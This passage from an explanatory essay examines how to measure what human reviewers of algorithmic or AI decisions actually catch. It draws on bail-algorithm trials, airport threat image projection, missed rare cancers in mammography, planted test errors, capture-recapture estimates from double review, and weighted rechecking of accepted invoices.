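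Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) have since published the paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, and the published abstract gives the same main findings.

### What happened in the full trial

The complete trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the recommendations modestly shifted decisions toward the recommended outcome. Among people with the second-highest score for risk of new crimes, 45% got a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not.

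Outcomes were similar with and without the assessment. New crimes followed in 28% of cases with it and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily produce, and there was also little difference in violent crime, missed court dates or days in jail. Danser and colleagues do not estimate how well the recommendation would have done alone, so the limits from the interim data are still the best evidence on that.

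They offer two tentative explanations. The assessment may have been poor at sorting people by risk, since people with high scores for missing court did so only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail, while the other 95% would behave the same way on either.

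If that estimate is right, it also limits what a better judge could achieve. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person would also have committed it on cash bail. A judge could greatly lower her error rate by this measure while preventing very little crime.

### Why the two bail studies disagree

In Dane County the judge did better than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues, who compared judges within one city, found that 90% of them did worse than theirs. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

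| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Release or detain | Signature bond or cash bail |
| How often the algorithm was harsh | 16% of cases | About 36% |
| How often the judges were harsh | 17% | About 25% |
| Measure | Misconduct among people released | Errors of leniency plus needless cash bail |
| Release rate | Equal for judge and algorithm | Whatever each one chose |

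A change in the release rate can reverse the result without any difference in skill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime. The judge demands cash bail from 250 people, including 20 of the 50. She makes 230 needless demands and 30 errors of leniency, a total of 260 errors. The algorithm demands cash bail from 360 people, including 30 of the 50, and makes 350 errors. But if the court demanded cash bail only from the 250 people with the highest scores, those 250 might include 25 of the 50. The algorithm would then make 225 needless demands and 25 errors of leniency, a total of 250 errors, which is 10 fewer than the judge.

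When the misconduct is rare, counting both errors equally favours the more lenient decision-maker. In this example, giving everybody a signature bond would produce only 50 errors, far fewer than the judge or the algorithm made. Because Dane County's algorithm recommended cash bail much more often than the judge imposed it, the algorithm would probably have made more errors for violent crime even if it had ranked people by risk slightly better than she did.

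Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on the question. A county that wants to know what would happen if it adopted the recommendations now needs their actual error rate, including the effect of their harshness. But a county can change the cutoff for cash bail much more easily than it can find better judges, so a comparison at equal release rates is more informative for a longer-term choice. Ben-Michael and colleagues could make that comparison with their existing data, because their method works for any rule that a computer can apply to the records, including one that requires cash bail from only the riskiest 25%.

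The algorithms may also differ in quality. Dane County's algorithm sorted people poorly, while the mid-Atlantic city used one built on local data. The judges may differ too. Angelova and colleagues found skilled and unskilled judges in the same court, but Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse all the decisions together, so their average could come from a few good judges or many ordinary ones. Access to the recommendation is a less likely explanation. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city always had it, but the judge in Dane County did better than the algorithm with or without it.

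The studies also deal differently with what they can't observe. Angelova and colleagues get a single estimate by assuming that a trend across judges continues beyond the data, while Ben-Michael and colleagues avoid that assumption and get a range. Neither result refutes the other, and a court elsewhere could not safely rely on either.

### Reviewers who correct the wrong errors

Outside the courts, researchers can often test the machine alone because they use tasks with known answers. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of such experiments. According to an MIT summary in Neuroscience News' *When Human-AI Teams Thrive and When They Don’t*, AI alone did better than people and AI together on decision tasks, but the two together did best on creative tasks such as producing text and images.

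In decision tasks, then, the typical person in these experiments made the machine's results worse. This is strong evidence against assuming that adding a reviewer helps. But an average over many tasks can't show what happens in one job, and an experiment that counts all errors equally would miss the value of a reviewer whose few corrections prevented most of the harm.

In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), people who monitored an algorithm's recommendations were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate, according to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*. If reviewers correct severe errors less often than mild ones, a catch rate exaggerates the value of review. Suppose a machine makes 90 errors that cause 1 unit of loss each and ten that cause 50 units each. A reviewer who corrects half of the small errors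 and one of the large ones has a catch rate of 46% but prevents only 16% of the loss.

The child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, who had heard the call and could look up the family's history, departed from the program's scores more often when the scores were wrong. A monitor who sees only a recommendation has less information, and the machine may make its worst errors on cases that are also hard for her. This would explain the difference between the two results, but it is a guess because the studies differ in so many other ways.

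Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists AI predictions for medical images. According to Angelova and colleagues, the predictions did not make a correct decision more likely on average unless the radiologists also received contextual information. This comparison measures how much the AI helps radiologists, so it does not show whether radiologists improve on the AI's decisions.

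In a randomised trial of student advising at Georgia State University, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) estimated that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of their interventions. Reviewers need such information to add something, but using it doesn't prove that the advisers made better choices, since the unskilled bail judges also used information the algorithm lacked.

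### Admissions officers who saw different scores

Lee and colleagues tested how much a score influences experts' real decisions. Admissions officers at a selective American university saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application, which predicted its chance of admission based on past decisions. The researchers built two models of similar accuracy, one trained on a single year of applications and the other on two years. For each of 19,545 applications in the 2022 cycle, the officers saw the score from one of the two models, chosen at random.

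The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants. If officers had followed the scores, applicants who happened to get the higher score would have been admitted much more often. They were actually admitted 0.42 percentage points more often (95% interval about −0.2 to 1.1).

Lee and colleagues conclude that the score had little influence. But only about 4% of these applicants were admitted when officers saw the lower score, so an increase of 1.1 percentage points would improve an applicant's chances by roughly a quarter. The trial shows that officers didn't copy the score, but the score may still have had an effect large enough to matter to applicants.

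Among applicants with a larger gap between their scores, of three to six points, the published admission rates work out at about 2.5% with the lower score and 3.4% with the higher one. This difference could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues see no consistent pattern in these results, but some signs in their breakdown appear to be reversed relative to the admission rates beside them.

Even a clear finding that the score had no influence on the officers would not show whether their review adds value. The score would not affect an officer who reads every essay with care, or one who admits people by lottery. Lee and colleagues accept this, and chose their measure partly because admissions have no agreed right answer. The measure can show that a reviewer is doing more than approving the machine's suggestions, which is useful where regulators suspect that human review is a formality.

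### Trials and rare disasters

The Dane County trial enrolled roughly 4,700 cases, which is large for a study of judges. In one group 28% of people were involved in new crimes, and in the other 27%, so the true effect of the assessment could be anything from a decrease of about 1.5 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5. If the assessment led judges to prevent one killing for every 1,000 defendants, that would be a very good reason to use it. But the share of people involved in new crimes would change by at most 0.1 points, which is almost certainly too small for the trial to detect.

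Counting killings separately would not have helped much. If killings followed one case in 1,000 without the assessment and one in 2,000 with it, researchers could have expected two or three killings in the full trial's group without the assessment and about one in the group with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, they would need about 94,000 cases, twenty times as many as in the Dane County trial.

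The same arithmetic applies to a trial that removes the reviewer, but there each missed disaster also happens to a real person. Researchers would have to stop the trial early if harm became obvious. If it didn't, the trial would measure only ordinary errors, and a reviewer who makes slightly more of those than the machine could still justify her salary by preventing a disaster in one decision out of 10,000.

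## Planted errors and independent second reviews

Removing a reviewer to find out what she catches is slow and sometimes dangerous, so an organisation can instead leave her in place and measure how many errors she misses. Her override log contains only the errors she noticed, so the organisation has to plant known errors among the decisions she reviews or have someone else check the same decisions.

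### False weapons in real luggage

Airports have been planting errors for at least twenty years. Checkpoint screeners do a task much like a reviewer's, since they look at many harmless X-ray images and very rarely a dangerous one, though they aren't correcting a machine's decisions. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message shows at once whether it was projected. She then looks at the bag again without the projected threat, or staff inspect the bag if the threat wasn't projected. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message also appears when she doesn't find a projected threat in time. Her catch rate on planted errors is the share of projected threats she finds.

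Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. The target was to add an image of a weapon to 2.9% of bags. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, which gave the researchers 1,184 covert tests for comparison. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones, about 90% by the later years.

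The projected images may be easier to spot. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked screeners to rate a sample of the images, and about a third looked unrealistic, according to Buser and colleagues. Screeners can also learn to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of them each year, so many may have stayed in use for several years. The catch rate rose over the four years, but the researchers can't tell how much of the rise came from screeners getting better and how much from the images becoming familiar.

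Planted images are more useful for comparing screeners. Screeners who found more projected weapons also found more real ones. If one screener had a 79% chance of passing a covert test, another whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had a chance of about 85%.

Comparing people takes many planted errors, because some screeners happen to get harder images than others. Early in the study, about 100 images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. By the last half-year, when nearly everybody scored well, the same reliability took 189 images. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 in that half-year would have taken 728 images, and no screener had seen that many. The EU requires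 extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, so some may have to retrain because of bad luck.

### Why people miss rare things

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports the experiment that started this line of research. Volunteers looked for a target, such as a tool, among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. They missed about 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when no more than 2% did.

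One explanation for why people miss rare targets is that, after pressing the "nothing there" button hundreds of times, they press it again before they have finished looking. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that letting people correct their last answer removes the effect in easy searches but not in difficult ones. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to people thinking about something else.

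Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, found a much larger drop among people searching for 78 kinds of illegal item in a game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so inexperience may explain some of the gap.

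The best test with professionals took place in a breast-screening service. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in one session of about three hours and missed only 12% of the cancers.

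Each of the 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in the clinic was found by at least one of the six readers in the later session, and seven were found by all six. The 30% is not the hospital's usual miss rate, because the researchers deliberately included some cancers that earlier readers had passed as normal. With only 50 cancers, chance alone also leaves a range of about 18% to 45% around that figure. The difference between the clinic and the later session is more reliable, because the cases were the same. No patient could come to harm in the later session, but if that changed anything, one would expect people to take more care in the clinic.

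### Looking less carefully or demanding more evidence

When errors are rare, a reviewer might become worse at telling them from sound decisions, or she might see the same signs as before but want more evidence before she objects. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to say nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't change consistently.

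If reviewers mostly demand more evidence, they should also make fewer mistaken overrides. In the breast-screening study, radiologists raised false alarms on 20% of the normal cases in the clinic and 27% in the later session, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real and 30 out of 10,000 women have cancer, radiologists reading as they did in the later session would find about five more cancers and call back about 700 more healthy women, or about 130 for each extra cancer. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so a lower catch rate is not always a sign of worse review. In cancer screening, though, many people would accept a lot of false alarms to find one more cancer.

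The average effect in the laboratory is probably larger than the effect at work. Small studies found bigger effects than large ones, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results. Caruso and colleagues could also obtain usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. The effect was stronger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right, and in some recent experiments on road hazards and blood cells, rarity had little effect without such feedback. Most reviewers of automated decisions seldom find out whether they were right, so they may be less affected. But radiologists don't get immediate feedback on the mammograms they pass either, and they still missed far more cancers in the clinic.

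### When the machine gets better

When a program makes fewer errors, its reviewer sees them less often and may catch a smaller share. Suppose a program makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions and the reviewer catches 85% of them. An update then cuts the errors to 50, and her catch rate drops to 60%.

| Per 10,000 decisions | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the machine | 500 | 50 |
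| Caught | 425 | 30 |
| Missed | 75 | 20 |

The decisions improved after the update, but by less than the machine's own results suggest. The machine's errors fell by 90%, but the errors the reviewer missed fell by only 73%. An employer who assumed that she would still catch 85% of errors would expect her to miss seven or eight, but she missed 20. Her interventions fell by 93%, and the employer couldn't tell from her log that this was partly because she was catching a smaller share of the errors.

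This matters most when a reviewer's value depends on catching rare, severe errors. The game suggests that people adjust to how often each kind of item appears, not only to the overall rate. Stopping $20 overcharges every day may therefore not keep a reviewer alert to a fraudulent $5 million transfer.

If she caught such transfers only 27% of the time, as players did with the rarest items, a $1 review would still pay for itself as long as the software let one through more than once in 1.35 million decisions. She may also catch a larger share than the players did if she knows to look longer at large payments.

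### How many errors to plant

An employer who plants errors in half of a reviewer's cases measures how she works when errors are common. In such a test, the radiologists caught 88% of the cancers, but they had caught 70% of the same cancers in the clinic. The test therefore showed a miss rate of 12%, less than half their clinical rate of 30%.

Planting errors rarely enough to avoid this takes time. At a rate of one planted error in 200 cases, a reviewer has to see 12,000 cases to encounter 60 of them, which is about six months of work at 100 cases a day. In the breast-screening study, each of the 14 radiologists saw only about seven of the inserted cases, so the researchers treated the group as a single reader. An employer with many reviewers can likewise measure the group's average catch rate long before it can estimate any one person's. If the machine makes an error only once in 100,000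 decisions, even one planted error in 200 is unrealistically frequent, and the measured catch rate is best read as an upper estimate.

Planted errors can also make reviewers better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the displays contained a T. Adding 50 planted Ts, each followed by feedback, helped the students find more of the real ones. In a version with eye tracking and two kinds of target, the share of real targets found rose from 68% to 76%. The researchers conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback matters less.

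An employer who plants errors for one month and then stops has therefore measured better reviewing than they will get afterwards. Continuing to plant errors measures the reviewing the employer actually gets, and may also improve it.

The improvement was limited to the kind of target planted. In another experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, but planting only Ts made them no better at finding Os. Eye tracking in a similar experiment showed that people looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen planted most often, and did not inspect more letters in total. Planting overcharges in invoices may therefore do nothing to help reviewers detect fraud, and it doesn't measure how well they detect it. The employer has to plant the kinds of severe errors he wants reviewers to catch.

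Other ways of helping people notice rare targets have mostly failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists several that researchers tried in 2007, such as forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased detection, and they also produced more false alarms. Becker and colleagues saw no increase in false alarms, but people hardly ever gave one in their task anyway.

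### Planting errors in an AI system's work

Most of this evidence comes from people searching pictures. A reviewer of AI-written code or contracts has to follow an argument as well as look for something out of place. The method is easier to apply to that work than the existing numbers are, because the size of the effect could be quite different.

A company that wants to know whether its engineers catch security faults in an AI agent's code could take sound changes that the agent wrote, remove a check on who is allowed to see a customer's file, and send them for review under the agent's name. Faults that the agent actually made would be better, because an engineer inventing faults may choose ones that are easier to spot. The company has to discard any planted change that a reviewer approves. In the breast-screening study, the researchers blocked the inserted cases from any official reading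 and told a radiologist that a case had been inserted only if she tried to file an abnormal report.

The company should also plant correct changes, because otherwise an engineer who objected to everything would get a perfect score. Threat image projection had this weakness at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, where the system recorded only hits and misses on weapons. The other bags that screeners stopped couldn't be used to count false alarms, because many were rightly stopped for breaking rules about liquids or electronics.

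Telling reviewers that an alarm was not a test can also mislead them. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who hears that no projected weapon is present may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. An engineer who objects to a change and learns that nobody planted it could make the same mistake, so the message should tell her to keep investigating.

### Two reviewers and one formula

An independent second review measures missed errors without planting any. In a blind double review, two people examine the same decisions without knowing each other's conclusions. Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, uses roughly this method, according to Chen and Howe. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third reads it if they disagree.

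If both reviewers miss cancer on a mammogram, nobody looks at the image again. But the number of errors that both reviewers find helps estimate how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same idea, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the next catch has a mark.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a batch of decisions, another finds 30, and 24 of them are the same. The first reviewer found 24 of the second reviewer's 30 errors, or 80%. If she is equally good at finding the rest, her 40 errors are 80% of the total, which must be 50. In general,

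N = n1 × n2 / m

where N is the estimated number of errors, n1 and n2 are the numbers that each reviewer found, and m is the number that both found. The second reviewer's catch rate is 30 out of 50, or 60%. Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different errors, so four got past both of them.

Even when everything works as it should, the estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The total could be anywhere from about 47 to 60 errors, so both reviewers could have missed between one and 14. Somebody also has to confirm that the 46 are real errors, because reviewers can agree on a mistaken override.

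### When both reviewers miss the same errors

The formula assumes that the second reviewer is as likely to find an error the first missed as one the first caught. If the batch contained another ten errors that neither reviewer could have found, the counts would still be 40, 30 and 24, and the estimate would still be 50. But the true total would be 60, so the catch rates would be 67% and 50% instead of 80% and 60%, and 14 errors would have got past both reviewers instead of four.

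How often this happens depends on why people miss things. In an experiment that Chen and Howe cite, when one person missed a rare target, the other tended to miss it too. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. It showed 34 volunteers the same displays of letters twice, and they missed about 22% of the targets that stood apart from other letters and 31% of those in a crowd. If misses were pure chance, missing a target once would not make a person more likely to miss it again, whereas if the target itself were always the cause, people would miss the same ones both times. The results were about 20% of the way from the first extreme to the second for separate targets, and 30% for crowded ones.

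Misses were therefore mostly a matter of chance, which favours double review. But even this much repetition is enough to mislead the formula. Applying it to the averages from this experiment, as if each look were a separate reviewer, gives roughly the following:

| Per 100 targets | Separate targets | Crowded targets |
|---|---|---|
| Found at each look | 78 | 69 |
| Found at both looks | 64 | 54 |
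| Total estimated by the formula | 95 | 88 |
| Missed twice, by the formula | 3 | 4 |
| Missed twice, in fact | 8 | 16 |

The formula's estimate of the total is only 5% to 12% too low, which may be good enough for judging a reviewer's catch rate. But its estimate of the number of targets missed twice is too low by a factor of about three or four, and an employer needs that number to know how many errors remain in the accepted decisions.

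A second reviewer might catch errors that the first would miss twice, if those misses are due to the reviewer rather than the target. Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026), in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, conclude that the target is the cause, so a second reviewer would have trouble with the same targets. In earlier work that Wolfe and colleagues describe, the targets that people missed twice tended to be faint, and a well-disguised fraud is similarly hard to see.

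Letting the second reviewer see the first one's conclusions makes the problem worse. If she copies some of them, the overlap grows and the estimated total shrinks. A language model used as the second reviewer could have a similar effect if it is closely related to the model that made the decisions, since the two may make similar judgments.

The formula can also overestimate the total number of errors. Suppose the first reviewer specialises in security faults and the second in wrong calculations. The first might find 40 errors and the second 30, with only 12 in common, and the formula would give a total of 100. If there were really 65, both reviewers would have caught a larger share of the errors than the estimate implies. The company could avoid this by applying the formula separately to security faults and calculation errors, if both reviewers look for both. It could also plant a few severe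 errors in the batch and see how often both reviewers miss the same one.

Double review also costs twice as much, so Chen and Howe tested whether one reviewer could do as well with planted targets. In their laboratory experiments, pairs of volunteers searched images independently for rare targets, and a third person settled disagreements. Other images were seen by a single volunteer, with added images raising the share that contained a target from 4% to 44%. In the first experiment, volunteers took an average of 23 seconds to decide that an image had no target when the extra images were included, compared with 14 seconds without them. They seemed to find more of the real targets but also gave more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they were better at telling images with targets from images without. Each experiment had only seven pairs, so it could have missed a moderate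 advantage for either arrangement.

### Rechecking a sample of accepted decisions

An organisation that rechecks only a random sample of accepted decisions learns more from the same effort if it samples high-stakes decisions more heavily.

Suppose a reviewer accepted 100,000 invoices, of which 1,000 were large. A simple random sample of 600 would contain about six large ones. If ten of the large invoices were wrong, there would be a 94% chance of finding none of those ten. The firm could instead recheck 300 large invoices and 300 small ones:

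| | Large invoices | Small invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Rechecked | 300 | 300 |
| Errors found | 3 | 6 |
| Invoices that each recheck represents | 3.3 | 330 |
| Estimated errors | 10 | 1,980 |

To estimate its error rate, the firm has to weight each error by the number of invoices that the rechecked one represents. This gives 1,990 errors, or 2.0%, whereas dividing the nine errors found by the 600 invoices rechecked would give 1.5%. If an error costs $50,000 on a large invoice and $20 on a small one, the ten errors on large invoices cost $500,000 and the 1,980 on small ones about $40,000. The firm would therefore do well to recheck the remaining 700 large invoices.

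The same method works with any sign of risk that the firm knows beforehand, such as a very short review time or a new version of the software. But every accepted decision must have some chance of being selected, and the firm must know that chance. If the firm rechecks only suspicious decisions, it can't estimate how many errors are among the rest, however it weights the results.

Suppose the firm rechecks 300 small invoices and finds no error. By the rule of three, the error rate among small invoices is probably no more than 1%, or 990 errors. At $20 each, those would cost less than $20,000, so the firm can stop worrying about small invoices. If it finds no error in 300 of the 1,000 large invoices, there could still be about eight among the other 700. At $5 million each, those would cost about $40 million, so finding no error in the sample is little reassurance about large invoices.

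A firm also learns little about a reviewer from a clean sample unless it knows how often the machine is wrong. If the software makes one error in 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who approves everything without looking leaves an error rate of 0.1%. A sample of 300 of her decisions would contain no error 74% of the time. To show that she catches anything, the firm would need a much larger sample or a test with planted errors.

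The second reviewer is also looking for rare errors and can miss them for the same reasons as the first. If she catches only 70% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 rules out an error rate above 1.4%, instead of 1%. She will also be less inclined to search hard if she knows that a colleague has already approved every file. The firm could mix in a few planted errors and some decisions that the first reviewer overrode. This would keep her from assuming that everything is fine and let the firm estimate what share of errors she misses.
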